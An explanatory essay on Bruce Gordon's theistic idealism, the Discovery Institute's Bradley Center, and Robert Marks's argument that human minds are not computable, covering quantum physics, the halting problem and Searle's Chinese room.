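# Bruce L. Gordon and the Discovery Institute's Critique of AI and AGI

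## The Discovery Institute's work on AI and Bruce Gordon's part in it

Bruce L. Gordon is a philosopher of physics at Houston Christian University. He is also a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that some features of life and the universe come from a designing mind rather than unguided natural processes. Since 2018 the institute has also run a centre on artificial intelligence (AI), whose leading figures argue that people are not machines and that machines will never match the human mind.

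Gordon, a philosopher of physics, is involved in the debate about AI because the institute's case depends on an account of what a mind is. If a mind is just a working brain, it is hard to see why engineers could not in principle build something that does the same work. Gordon denies that minds are physical. He holds theistic idealism, the view that God and the minds God creates are the only substances, and that the physical world is experience God gives to those minds. He explained how quantum physics led him to this view in the interviews that make up *Neuroscience, Quantum Physics, and the Nature of Reality* (2022), from Mind Matters, the outlet of the institute's AI centre.

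### The Walter Bradley Center

The institute announced the centre in June 2018 in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI*. The announcement opens with the question of whether people are creatures made for a purpose or "meat-clad robots" that evolution produced by chance. It then covers whether computers can host minds, whether AI will put large numbers of people out of work, whether it threatens privacy, and whether the physicist Stephen Hawking was right to fear a catastrophe.

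It helps to ask separately whether a machine could be conscious, whether it could equal human abilities, and whether it could be dangerous, because an answer to one question does not settle the others. A machine with no inner life could still do most people's jobs and cause great harm. Gordon's work bears directly on consciousness, and only indirectly, if at all, on abilities and danger.

The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence opened on 11 July 2018 at Seattle's Museum of Flight. It is named after an engineer who taught at Texas A&M and Baylor universities and co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), an early book in the intelligent design movement. Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor who had long worked on neural networks, became its director, and Marks (2026) still lists himself as director.

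The Walter Bradley Center's *About the Center* gives its mission as exploring the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the belief that humans differ in kind from animals and machines. The Center starts from that belief, so its researchers set out to describe the difference between people and machines rather than to test whether there is one. According to the same statement, people already know at a fundamental level that they are not machines, but stop believing it because of faulty thinking. This starting point doesn't make the Center's arguments bad, since their quality depends on their premises and logic, but it does make the Center unlikely to publish a finding against human exceptionalism.

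Much of the Center's agenda is practical, including healthy habits in the use of technology, education that keeps people ahead of automation, enterprise, and suitable technologies for developing countries. William Dembski, a mathematician and one of the best-known advocates of intelligent design, pressed this side of the work in his speech for the launch, which Marks read out in his absence. Dembski warned in *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation* that the Center would fall short of its promise if it did no more than argue with futurists that machines would never supersede humans. He had no doubt about that argument and saw no evidence at all that machines would reach human intelligence, but he worried that people might come to think of themselves as machines and lower their humanity to match.

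Dembski also wanted the Center to air arguments from metaphysics, consciousness, language, quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem (a result on the limits of formal proof) and "Chinese rooms", a reference to John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. He did not think all these arguments were equally good. Metaphysics, consciousness and quantum mechanics are Gordon's subjects, so his work fits those parts of the Center's programme.

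Mind Matters publishes articles and a podcast, *Mind Matters News*, which Marks hosts. By March 2026, the institute's intelligent design podcast, ID the Future, was carrying a new *Mind Matters News* episode every month, according to the notes to *What Separates AI From the Qualities of the Human Mind* (2026). In *Angus Menuge* (2026), an episode ID the Future carried in September, Marks and his co-host Pat Flynn talked to the philosopher Angus Menuge about a paper called "Powers of the Soul Beyond AI".

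The launch drew a mixed response from at least one scientist who works with the technology. *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* is a discussion on the forum of Peaceful Science, a community of scholars that discusses science and faith. The opening post is by a researcher who applies machine learning to problems at the intersection of biology, chemistry and medicine. He is almost certainly S. Joshua Swamidass, the community's founder, since the biography attached to Swamidass (2019), *Launching Peaceful Science*, describes the same work.

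He was glad to see the institute move beyond the "anti-evolution drum" it had beaten for 25 years. He thought that everyone cared about AI and that much of the debate would concern values and the kind of society people want, so the institute's advocates might contribute something even without deep technical knowledge. But he worried that the institute was moving into his own field, where he would face a new set of disputes with people he considered friends if his hopes failed. A donor to the institute replied that a forward-looking movement was better than one that people see mainly as a negative polemic.

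The hope was reasonable, but the expectation behind it only partly fits the Center. On its mission page, the Center also states as fact that computers cannot perform "nonalgorithmic operations", and it says human creativity has nonalgorithmic aspects. This is a claim about computation, and judging it takes technical knowledge.

### Positions on the mind

Much of the dispute depends on a few positions in the philosophy of mind. *A Landscape of Consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) arranges theories of consciousness roughly from physicalist to non-physicalist, with the many varieties of materialism at one end and idealism near the other.

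Physicalism, or materialism, is the view that everything real, including minds, is physical or wholly depends on the physical. Reductive physicalists hold that a toothache is activity in the nerves and brain, much as lightning is a discharge of electricity. Non-reductive physicalists hold that the ache depends on that activity but is not the same thing. Eliminative materialists deny that beliefs and feelings, as people ordinarily speak of them, exist. Naturalism is the broader view that nature is all there is, with no God or souls outside it.

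The computational theory of mind adds the claim that thinking is a kind of computation. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill in her head goes through a series of steps, and a program can go through the same ones. On this theory, the right program could in principle think, not merely imitate thought. *Will AI Succeed?* includes a 1995 passage in which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that computers had already been thinking for 35 years.

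Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of, just as a mousetrap can be wood or plastic so long as it catches mice. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature wince, complain and pull away. Functionalism is often combined with the computational theory of mind, but a functionalist need not think that these functions are computations. Physicalists also need not believe that machines can think. They can hold that consciousness depends on some feature of living tissue that computers lack, so someone can doubt that machines could be conscious without believing in souls.

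Dualists think that a purely physical account of the mind leaves something out. Substance dualists hold that mind and body are two distinct things, so the mind may survive the body's death. Property dualists hold the more modest view that there is only one thing, the brain, but that it has both physical properties, such as its weight, and non-physical ones, such as the experience of smelling coffee.

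Hylomorphism comes from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, and holds that the soul is the form of the body. Hylomorphists think of a living person as one being, much as a bronze statue is one object with both a shape and a material. Aristotle held that the form does not exist without the matter, but Aquinas, to allow for life after death, held that the human soul can exist apart from the body in an incomplete condition. Gordon classes hylomorphism as a kind of dualism, though some of its defenders would object that form and matter are two principles of one thing, not two things.

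Idealism, unlike physicalism, treats mind as basic. For an idealist like Gordon, a table is a stable pattern in experience, brown to look at and hard to knock on, with no material substance behind it. Gordon traces his version to George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Anglican bishop. Mind Matters' *Mind Before Matter* (2025) summarises it as the view that God presents the world to all created minds together, which is why two people in a room see the same table. Gordon insists that these created minds are real immaterial substances. He disagrees here with the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, who held that people too are thoughts of God.

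He also distinguishes his idealism from Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that material things may well exist but that nobody can know them as they are in themselves, whereas Gordon makes a claim about what exists. Idealism does not have to be religious. In March 2024 the Essentia Foundation, which promotes idealism, published Gordon's (2024) essay *Does quantum mechanics beckon the end of naturalism?*, in which he argued that quantum mechanics points to a transcendent mind. The foundation added a note saying that it considers idealism and naturalism entirely compatible.

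### Gordon's career and his route to Mind Matters

Gordon earned a degree in applied mathematics and a master's in philosophy at the University of Calgary, a master's in theology at Westminster Theological Seminary, and a doctorate in the philosophy of physics at Northwestern University. He wrote his dissertation with Arthur Fine, a leading philosopher of quantum theory. He also holds a diploma in piano performance. Academic Influence's *Bruce Gordon* lists his current post as Professor of the History and Philosophy of Science at Houston Christian University. Older pages list him as an associate professor and use the university's former name, Houston Baptist University.

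Gordon is affiliated with the Discovery Institute through its intelligent design arm, the Center for Science and Culture, not through the Bradley Center. Houston Baptist University's *Bruce Gordon, PhD* records that he was once research director there, and he remains a senior fellow. He has taught a course on intelligent design theory, and in 2020 he published a history of how the movement's summer seminars began. He edited *The Nature of Nature* (2011), a collection on the role of naturalism in science, with Dembski, and *Biological Information* (2013) with Marks, Dembski and others. He had therefore worked with Marks, the Bradley Center's director, and Dembski, who wrote its launch speech, well before the centre existed.

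Gordon came to the AI programme as an interview guest. His host, Michael Egnor, is a neurosurgeon who leans towards Aquinas and had heard him speak at a conference on the mind about a year earlier. Their first conversation, Mind Matters' *Bruce Gordon On Idealism and the Nature of Reality (Part I)* (2021), came out on 8 April 2021, and Mind Matters reissued it with its sequels as one episode in January 2022. A second set began in May 2024 with Mind Matters' *Mind Over Matter* (2024). The 73-minute interview released in 2025, Mind Matters' *Beyond Materialism* (2025), appears to be that second set joined together, since the summaries match and Egnor refers partway through to their "last session".

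The later interviews were prompted by *Minding the Brain* (Menuge, Krouse and Marks, 2023), a book from the institute's own press. Gordon wrote two of its 25 chapters, "Mind over matter: idealism ascendant" and "Consciousness and quantum information". The book has 23 contributors, and three of its chapters are online only. All the contributors agree that there is evidence that the mind is more than the brain, according to an excerpt from the introduction in Mind Matters' *An Introduction to Minding the Brain*.

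They disagree about what the mind is instead. Stewart Goetz and Charles Taliaferro write on substance dualism, and James Madden on what he calls "mere hylomorphism". Douglas Axe offers a commonsense defence of idealism, and Gordon makes his own case for it in the next chapter. In the last chapter, Dembski proposes "informational realism" as a way to dissolve the mind-body problem. These positions compete, because substance dualism holds that a person has a material body distinct from the mind, while Gordon holds that there are no material substances and so a body cannot be one.

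The chapter titles suggest different views even on computation. Eric Holloway and Marks contribute "Human creativity based on naturalism does not compute", which fits Marks's wider argument that some human traits are beyond any algorithm. The next chapter, by Winston Ewert, is called "The human mind's sophisticated algorithm and its implications".

The editors say openly that they do not endorse every view in the book and that they chose to develop a set of non-materialist frameworks. Because the book was built around the rejection of materialism, the agreement of its 23 authors on that point does not amount to 23 independent pieces of evidence against materialism. Equally, an objection to one author's positive theory may not apply to the others. If Gordon's reading of quantum mechanics fails, that does not weaken Madden's hylomorphism or Marks's argument about algorithms.

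Gordon himself has apparently not addressed AI. He and Egnor do not discuss it in the 2025 interview, which covers physicalism, dualism, hylomorphism, quantum mechanics, free will and near-death experiences. In the full transcript, the words "artificial intelligence" occur only in the closing credit, as part of the Bradley Center's name. The 2021 conversations do not discuss AI either. The items collected under his name in Mind Matters' *Bruce Gordon* deal with idealism, quantum physics, consciousness and college rankings. The closest to the subject is the rankings piece, which mentions machine learning as a tool for building better rankings (Mind Matters, 2021), but that remark is the article writer's, not Gordon's.

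A wider search found no direct statement by Gordon on AI, on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks) or on the risks of AI. His appearance on the Center's podcast does not show that he shares its position. Any implications of his idealism for machines have to be inferred from what he says about minds.

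## Gordon's case against materialism and what it implies for machine minds

Gordon reaches theistic idealism by elimination. In the 2025 Mind Matters interview, he takes the main theories of mind in order, starting with the most materialist, gives a reason to reject each, and accepts what remains. The conclusion doesn't follow if any of the rejected theories is still viable. He therefore adds two arguments, one from the principle that everything that could have been otherwise has an explanation, and one from quantum physics.

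The Essentia Foundation answered Gordon by name in the note it attached to his 2024 essay. The other replies come from philosophers and physicists answering this type of argument, often before Gordon made his version.

### Three kinds of physicalism

Gordon begins with eliminative materialism, which denies that beliefs exist. A quick objection is that eliminativists seem to believe their own theory. Gordon thinks this may be a little unfair, since they can answer that the objection assumes what is in dispute. His own objection is that eliminativists want to call the ordinary picture of the mind false, but then something has to be false. If it isn't a belief, they need an account of meaning that does without truth and falsity, and Gordon doubts that they can produce one.

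The eliminativist Paul Churchland compared this kind of objection to a vitalist's argument that anyone who denies vital spirit must be dead, and so cannot mean what he says. A pattern of brain activity might also be accurate or inaccurate, as a map is, without being a belief. Most physicalists accept that people have beliefs, so Gordon's case against physicalism depends more on his other objections.

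Gordon accuses reductive physicalists of making a category mistake. In his view, a physical state is intrinsically incapable of being conscious or being about something, so ascribing either property to it is like asking what the number seven weighs. He connects this with what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes come with any experience at all.

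The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the phrase "category mistake" famous by using it against dualists in 1949. Functionalists would say that Gordon is looking for the wrong sort of property, because they think what matters is what a brain state does. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain intentionality along these lines. For example, a fuel gauge carries information about the tank, and it can be wrong because it has a function.

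Felt experience is harder to treat this way. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish deny that experience has the private, indescribable qualities people attribute to it, and try to explain why brains produce the conviction that it does. Many philosophers find this incredible, and Gordon surely would too. But he has to prove the "intrinsically incapable" claim, and calling the opposite view a category mistake assumes it. He has pointed to a real gap in physicalist explanations but hasn't shown that nobody can fill it.

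Gordon thinks non-reductive physicalism and property dualism fail in similar ways. On both views, he says, mental properties depend on the brain but have no effects of their own. Someone's belief that the bus is coming would then not cause her to run. If no law connects the belief to the brain state underneath it, she also has no reason to expect the belief to be true. The same applies to her belief in physicalism, so the theory undermines itself.

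This is a good objection to a theory with both defects, but many versions have at most one. Donald Davidson argued that no strict laws connect the mental and the physical, but he also held that every mental event is a physical event and therefore has effects. Jaegwon Kim objected that the mental properties of such events would still cause nothing. Gordon mentions in *A Quantum-Theoretic Argument Against Naturalism*, a chapter in *The Nature of Nature*, that Barry Loewer and Sydney Shoemaker have answered Kim, but he doesn't discuss their answers. Chalmers, a property dualist, proposes laws that tie experience to the brain. Given such laws, a person whose brain tracks buses reliably would have mostly true beliefs about buses, whether or not the beliefs themselves caused any behavior.

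Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who devised integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system act on one another as a unified whole. Gordon thinks Tononi is wrong to equate the two but values his research as a way of finding correlations. Similarly, he says the brain's link with consciousness is more one of correlation than causation.

Correlations alone cannot settle this, because Tononi and Gordon would both expect to find them. Interventions are usually better evidence of causation, and Egnor gave an example in the earlier Mind Matters conversations when he said that he would go blind if someone cut his optic nerves. Gordon can accept this because in the 2011 chapter he favours an unusual view of causation, on which only agents truly cause anything. On that view a match does not cause a fire either, so the claim that brains don't cause minds does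 not distinguish brains from other physical objects.

### Dualism and the dispute with Egnor

Gordon has much more sympathy for dualists and says he wouldn't try very hard to change their minds. His main worry is that if the soul thinks and the living union of soul and body also thinks, every thought seems to have two thinkers. He raises this objection against Aquinas's hylomorphism and against dualists who treat a person as a composite. Dualists who say that only the soul thinks avoid the problem. Gordon's case against them depends more heavily on quantum physics, which he believes leaves no material substance that a body could be.

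Egnor uses neuroscience to defend Aquinas. He cites Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who operated on conscious patients and noticed that seizures can cause movements, sensations, emotions and memories, but never abstract thought such as calculus. He also cites Roger Sperry's studies of patients who had undergone surgery to cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. The surgery divided their perception but, on Egnor's reading, not their intellect or will. He concludes, as Aquinas held, that the senses depend on the brain in a way that abstract thought does not.

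Gordon replied that changes to the brain can also shut down the intellect. Egnor agreed, and said that the brain is necessary but not sufficient for abstract thought. Gordon's other objection was based on near-death experiences. If Aquinas was right that a soul is diminished without its body, Gordon would expect it to lose its senses, yet people who have come close to death often report seeing and hearing more vividly than before. Egnor answered that a separated soul might perceive as angels do, and that survivors can only describe the experience in the language of embodied people. Gordon calls the literature on near-death experiences anecdotal, so it is weak evidence for choosing between two theories of the soul.

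By the 2025 interview, Egnor and Gordon were close to agreement. Egnor said idealism did not naturally account for the difference between abstract and concrete thought. Gordon said an idealist can draw the same distinction within experience, between the forms of things and their sensory content. When Egnor asked why he didn't just embrace hylomorphism, Gordon said that in a way he had, except that he regards matter as only an appearance. If idealism can accommodate hylomorphism this easily, Penfield's observation can't be evidence for one over the other. A physicalist can explain it too, since a seizure is a burst of disordered firing and calculus takes a long series of ordered steps.

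Gordon also rejects panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature. He objects that nobody has explained how the tiny experiences of particles could combine into one human experience. This leaves him with idealism, but he has not yet argued for God. He rejects Bernardo Kastrup's naturalistic idealism because he thinks it cannot explain why there is a world to experience.

### Brute facts

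That objection relies on the principle of sufficient reason, the claim that whatever could have been otherwise has an explanation. Gordon argues that the physical universe could have been different or absent, so it needs an explanation. Anything physical would need explaining in turn, so he concludes that the series of explanations has to end in something that exists necessarily and isn't physical.

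Egnor put the usual reply to Gordon, that the universe just is. Bertrand Russell said much the same in a 1948 radio debate with the Jesuit philosopher Frederick Copleston. Gordon objects that if the universe can exist for no reason, then anything in it might too, and nobody could tell which things have explanations. In the 2024 essay he took this further, arguing that something without an explanation has no objective probability, so it isn't even unlikely that a person's present perceptions and memories are occurring for no reason at all.

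Defenders of brute facts can resist this slide by holding that explanation stops at the most basic laws, or at the first state of the universe. They can still look for the cause of a power cut, because science needs many things to have explanations, but not everything. Gordon's claim about probability also fits badly with quantum physics. As he himself insists, there is no physical reason why one radium atom decays today and another doesn't. Yet physicists know that half of a sample of radium's most common isotope will decay in about 1,600 years. Gordon can still ask why that regularity holds, but he can't say that events without a sufficient reason have no definite probability.

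Peter van Inwagen has pressed a further objection to the principle in general. If a necessary being fully explains everything else, it seems that nothing could have been otherwise. Gordon avoids this by making creation a free decision, which God bases on a complete ranking of reasons. But Gordon holds that people choose freely only if they could have chosen differently. If God's decision is free in that sense, the reasons don't fix the outcome, and Gordon has accepted an explanation that leaves other outcomes open. A naturalist can likewise say that the state of an atom explains its decay by making it probable. Gordon might answer that reasons explain in a way that chances do not, but he would have to argue for that separately.

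### Chance and correlation in quantum physics

In his 2011 chapter, Gordon uses the principle to argue against naturalism. Naturalists can appeal only to physical things and what depends on them. He argues that certain quantum phenomena have no explanation of that kind but must have some explanation, and that naturalism is therefore false.

The best evidence for his second step is the behaviour of entangled particles, which he illustrates with pairs of electrons. If experimenters measure the spin of both electrons in a pair along the same direction, one is always "up" and the other "down", although each electron on its own is equally likely to be either. The obvious explanation is that the electrons left their source with opposite results already fixed for every direction.

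John Bell proved in 1964 that this cannot be right if quantum mechanics is. For any three directions a, b and c, let P(a, b) be the chance that the first electron is up along a and the second is up along b. On the obvious explanation, the first electron in such a pair carries the answers "up along a" and "down along b", as well as an answer for c. If its answer for c is "down", its partner would be up along c, so the pair counts toward P(a, c). If its answer is "up", the pair counts toward P(c, b). So P(a, b) cannot exceed P(a, c) + P(c, b).

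In quantum mechanics, each of these chances is ½ sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two directions. With a and b at right angles and c halfway between them, P(a, b) is 0.25 and the other two add up to about 0.15. Experimental results match quantum mechanics. When Gordon wrote, physicists had closed the two main loopholes only in separate experiments. Several teams closed both at once in 2015, which strengthened this part of his case.

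Gordon goes too far when he says in the interview that an event on one side of the universe can instantaneously affect something on the other. According to the no-signalling theorem, the nearby electron is measured as spin-up half the time whatever the distant experimenter does, so nobody can send a message this way. The correlation appears only when the two experimenters compare their records. But the theorem doesn't explain the correlation, so Gordon can accept it and still ask for an explanation.

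Arthur Fine, who supervised Gordon's dissertation, and Bas van Fraassen have both argued that quantum correlations between distant particles need no explanation. Gordon thinks this is irrational. He asks how anyone who accepts unexplained correlations could accuse two students of cheating when they sat side by side and wrote identical essays. The question is fair, but the explanation might be physical without being local. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have positions, and their motion is guided by a wave that links them even when they are far apart. Gordon objects that the theory doesn't extend well to quantum fields and doesn't predict antimatter. Bohmians are still working on this, and according to *The Fundamentality of Fields* (2022), their work contains the most careful debate so far about whether particles or fields are more fundamental.

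Another option is the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. It holds that every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Gordon objects that if every result is certain to happen, each has a probability of one, and the probabilities of quantum mechanics disappear. David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that a rational person who is about to branch should still weight the branches by the usual quantum probabilities. Critics doubt that their assumptions about rationality are as uncontroversial as they seem. Gordon mentions Wallace's work and says the question is still open, which is a large concession because his argument depends on ruling out the alternatives. He also suggests that the branches could be God's knowledge of what is possible, with only one made actual. This makes many-worlds compatible with theism but gives no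 reason to prefer the theistic version.

Gordon also does not hold that a measurement needs a conscious observer. In the earlier Mind Matters conversations, he said that any interaction with a definite local result can count. He says that quantum reality doesn't exist until someone observes it, but the physics supports at most the claim that some properties depend on measurement, which a Geiger counter can perform. He relies on the principle of sufficient reason to get from measurement to mind, so the quantum argument is no stronger than that principle.

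### Are there electrons?

Near the end of the 2025 interview, Egnor brought up John Wheeler's idea that there might be only one electron, and Gordon answered that there are none. He relies on theorems by Gerhard Hegerfeldt and David Malament, which he says assume that an electron cannot be in more than one place at once or supply unlimited energy, along with "a couple of other minor technical restrictions". Under these assumptions, the electron has zero probability of being in any bounded region of space, however large.

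Malament's theorem has four explicit assumptions, which Halvorson and Clifton set out in *No place for particles in relativistic quantum theories?*

- Nobody can detect the particle in two separate regions at the same time.
- If the system shifts in space or time, the probabilities of detecting it shift in the same way.
- The particle's energy has a lowest level.
- A measurement in one region cannot affect the statistics of measurements in another region that light has not had time to reach. Physicists call this microcausality.

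Malament also assumes that there is no preferred state of rest. Halvorson and Clifton proved one version without that assumption, another for particles whose location is blurred, and a third for counts of particles in quantum field theory. They trace the problem to microcausality, a substantial assumption that Gordon lists in his 2011 chapter. Microcausality is a ban on faster-than-light signalling, so his argument against electrons depends on the same limit that undermines his talk of instantaneous effects.

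Halvorson and Clifton agree with Gordon that there are no localisable particles, but they treat talk of such particles as a fiction that is really about quantised fields. On their account, objects appear to have locations because a detector's measurements are so nearly local that nobody could tell the difference in practice. Malament also thought that his result pushes physicists towards fields, according to *Localizable Particles in the Classical Limit of Quantum Field Theory* (2021), and *The Fundamentality of Fields* says the general view is that fields are more fundamental than particles. To get from "no location" to "no physical thing", Gordon adds the premise that a material object must occupy a definite volume of space. But physicists count the Earth's magnetic field as physical even though it has no sharp edge.

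Gordon anticipates this reply. He cites David Baker, who argues that the leading way of treating fields as basic is mathematically equivalent to a particle description, so the best arguments against particles also count against fields. Baker looks instead to the algebra of observables, the mathematical structure of measurable quantities. Gordon objects that a structure with no substance isn't physical. Baker's argument is serious, and what the physical world consists of remains an open question, but that uncertainty isn't evidence that the world consists of nothing.

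Some physicists also dispute the premises. Moretti (2026), in *Spatial Localization of Relativistic Quantum Systems*, argues that microcausality doesn't follow from the ban on signalling when the system is a particle. A complete search that finds a particle in one region also shows that it is nowhere else, so the measurement involves the whole of space. He points to models of blurred location that respect relativity, and concludes that Hegerfeldt ruled out only a very rigid notion of place. Halvorson and Clifton had answered a similar proposal by asking why anyone should assign a quantity to a region if nobody can measure it there. *Path integral and particle ontology* (2022) goes further than Moretti and defends particles as fundamental.

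Most people in this debate could accept that electrons are real but not fundamental. *Particles, Cutoffs and Inequivalent Representations* (2017) points out that doubts about whether non-fundamental things exist apply to molecules and planets as much as to particles. Gordon would accept the comparison, since he doesn't think planets are material substances either. For everyone else, it is a reason to conclude that electrons are not fundamental without denying that they exist.

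### What follows for machines

Applying this argument to computers is an inference that Gordon does not make himself. If matter cannot think, a computer cannot think merely by being a complicated arrangement of matter, whatever its program or size.

But the same is true of a brain. Gordon holds that the brain "constrains and channels" consciousness without producing it, and that brains, like computers and all other physical things, are patterns in the experience God gives to minds. In his view, people have minds because God created those minds and gave them experience through bodies. A machine would have a mind if God gave it one, and the elimination argument does not rule this out.

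Alan Turing made a similar point in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He considered the theological objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing was not much impressed by theological arguments, but he replied in the objector's own terms. He thought the objection limited God's power, since God could surely give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, presumably along with a better brain. He argued that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do, and would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

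Gordon can accept this more easily than many theists because he does not reserve souls for human beings. When Egnor explained why Aquinas thought animal souls perish with the body, Gordon replied that the grounds for denying animals a substantial soul did not seem definitive. He could still believe that God gives minds only to living things, or that only people bear God's image, but those would be theological reasons that he would need in addition to his argument against materialism.

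The argument also sets no limit on what a machine can do. Gordon accepts the regularities that physicists describe and disagrees with materialists about what lies behind them, so an engineer who became an idealist would have no reason to expect a computer to perform any differently. His belief that nothing determines a free choice doesn't set a limit either, because an undetermined choice isn't necessarily a cleverer one, and he doesn't say that free will lets people solve problems a machine can't. Showing such a limit would require a separate argument, such as Marks's claim that some human traits are non-computable. Egnor said that he could point to the neurons that move his thumb but not to any that enable him to do square roots. Whatever this shows about the intellect, it doesn't show a limit on machines, since a pocket calculator can also do square roots.

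## Robert Marks's argument that human minds are not computable

Robert Marks, the engineer who directs the Bradley Center, argues for the sort of limit on machines that Gordon's idealism does not supply. Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, calls AI "fantastically impressive" but denies that it will ever replace doctors, lawyers or design engineers. He doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

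1. Computers can only run algorithms, which are step-by-step sets of instructions.
2. Some tasks are provably non-algorithmic, meaning that no algorithm can do them.
3. People have non-algorithmic traits, including felt experience, understanding and creativity.
4. Therefore, no computer will ever have those traits.

If computers run only algorithms and people have traits that no algorithm can produce, Marks's conclusion that human minds are not computable seems to follow without any mathematics. The mathematics shows only that there are things no algorithm can do, so it supports his claim about people only if human traits are non-algorithmic in the same sense.

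Most computer scientists would accept that computers run only algorithms. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that this machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and tape. A supercomputer is much faster but can't compute anything this machine can't. Marks rightly applies this limit to modern AI and quantum computers.

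The Church-Turing thesis does not show that the brain is a computer. The philosopher Pigliucci (2013) complains that enthusiasts for the computational theory of mind credit Church and Turing with too much. Church and Turing proved that one universal machine can do whatever any particular Turing machine can, not that a computer can display every systematic pattern of responses to its environment. So Marks can fairly ask whether people do something that computers don't.

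### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, like shampoo instructions that end with "repeat". Running a program is not a reliable way to find out which kind it is, because a program that has run for a year might stop five seconds later. The halting problem is to write a single program that gives the right answer for every program and every input. Turing proved that nobody can. The proof, which Marks gives in an endnote, takes three steps:

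1. Suppose there is a tester H. For any program p and input i, H(p, i) outputs "halts" or "loops", and it is always right.
2. Build a program N that takes the text of any program p and runs H(p, p) to find out what p would do with its own text as input. If the answer is "halts", N goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "loops", N stops.
3. Run N on its own text. If H(N, N) outputs "halts", N loops. If it outputs "loops", N halts. H is wrong either way, so there is no such tester.

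Marks uses Goldbach's conjecture to show how useful a halting tester would be. The conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 7 + 3. It holds for every even number up to about four billion billion, but nobody has proved it. A student could write a program that goes through the even numbers in order and stops only if it finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever. A halting tester could determine whether the conjecture is true by examining the program, without running it.

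But Turing showed only that no single method works for all programs, not that any particular program is beyond analysis. For any single yes-or-no question, some algorithm trivially gives the right answer. If one program prints "Goldbach was right" and another prints "Goldbach was wrong", one of the two is correct, although nobody knows which. So a problem can be non-computable in Turing's sense only if it has infinitely many cases.

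Another of Marks's examples shows how someone can settle an infinite search without a halting tester. He spells out the digits of a number, counts the letters, and repeats the process with the count. For example, 16 is ONE SIX, which has six letters, SIX has three, THREE has five, FIVE has four, and FOUR has four. Marks asks whether every number ends at four and explains how a halting tester would answer. In a note, he adds that he suspects a proof would be easy, and there is a short one. No digit has more than five letters, so any number with two or more digits has fewer letters than its value. Repeating the count therefore leads to a single digit, and every single digit leads to four. Anyone who follows this proof knows that a program searching for a counterexample would never stop.

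A machine can also find proofs like this. Turing's theorem does not rule out a person or a machine proving Goldbach's conjecture, and Marks hopes for a proof.

### From programs to lemons

Marks uses the experience of biting into a lemon to argue that people have non-algorithmic traits. He argues that because nobody can fully convey the taste to a man born without taste or smell, nobody can write software that has the experience. He also describes a doctor setting his broken wrist, and says a program might describe the pain but could not duplicate it.

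That may well be true, but it isn't what Turing proved. A problem is non-computable in Turing's sense if no procedure gives the right answer in every case. The taste of a lemon is not a problem with right answers, and neither is its weight, so Turing's distinction applies to neither. Marks uses "non-algorithmic" to mean that following instructions does not produce the thing itself. Rain is also non-algorithmic in that sense, since a weather simulation doesn't make anyone wet, but this does not make rain non-computable in the way the halting problem is.

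He uses the word differently again when he says the scientific method is not an algorithm. His reason is that one of its steps is "form a hypothesis", with no instructions for doing so. This shows only that the usual description of the method is incomplete, and a complete one may still be possible.

The theorem would bear directly on the mind if people could do something that Turing proved no algorithm can do, but Marks doesn't claim that they can. His main example of a provably non-algorithmic task is deciding whether any given program will halt, which he says "currently looks to be beyond the ability of both man and machine". He also describes Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print the number three, but he doesn't suggest that people can.

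Marks made the same jump in 2019, at the Center's launch in Dallas. According to Mind Matters' *Computer Prof*, he explained the halting problem, then said there were also things about human beings that nobody could write code for. He thought creativity was the most testable example. In the book he defends this with the Lovelace test, which a program passes if it produces something its makers cannot explain. The test has nothing to do with halting, though it may be a reasonable test of creativity.

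Even if experience is not algorithmic, it doesn't follow that computers have no experience. A computer runs only algorithms, but it has other properties, such as giving off heat. Winston Ewert, a computer scientist who studied under Marks, discusses this in ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026). He thinks calling an abstract computation conscious makes no more sense than calling the quadratic formula conscious. But he treats it as a separate question whether a physical machine running a computation might produce consciousness as a side effect.

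The same distinction answers an argument by Eric Holloway, a programmer who often writes with Marks. In *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer* (Mind Matters, 2025), Holloway says that computations are abstract structures, so materialists who call the mind a computation have conceded that it is immaterial. But a physical process can carry out an abstract computation, just as baking a cake carries out a recipe.

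### The Chinese room

Marks's best reply is that describing an experience does not duplicate it, so a machine could say all the right things about pain and feel nothing. But he needs a reason to think this is true of every possible program, and he takes that reason from Searle rather than Turing.

In Marks's version of the Chinese room, Searle sits among filing cabinets, and people outside push questions in Chinese through a slot. He can't read them, but he matches the characters to a card, copies out the answer written there, and passes it back. To the people outside, he seems to know Chinese. Marks thinks that Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was a very large room of this kind. Searle's original 1980 version had a rule book for manipulating symbols instead of cards with ready-made answers. This makes it a better model of a computer, since no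 set of cabinets could hold a reply to every possible conversation. Searle argued that he would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so if that doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make the computer understand it either.

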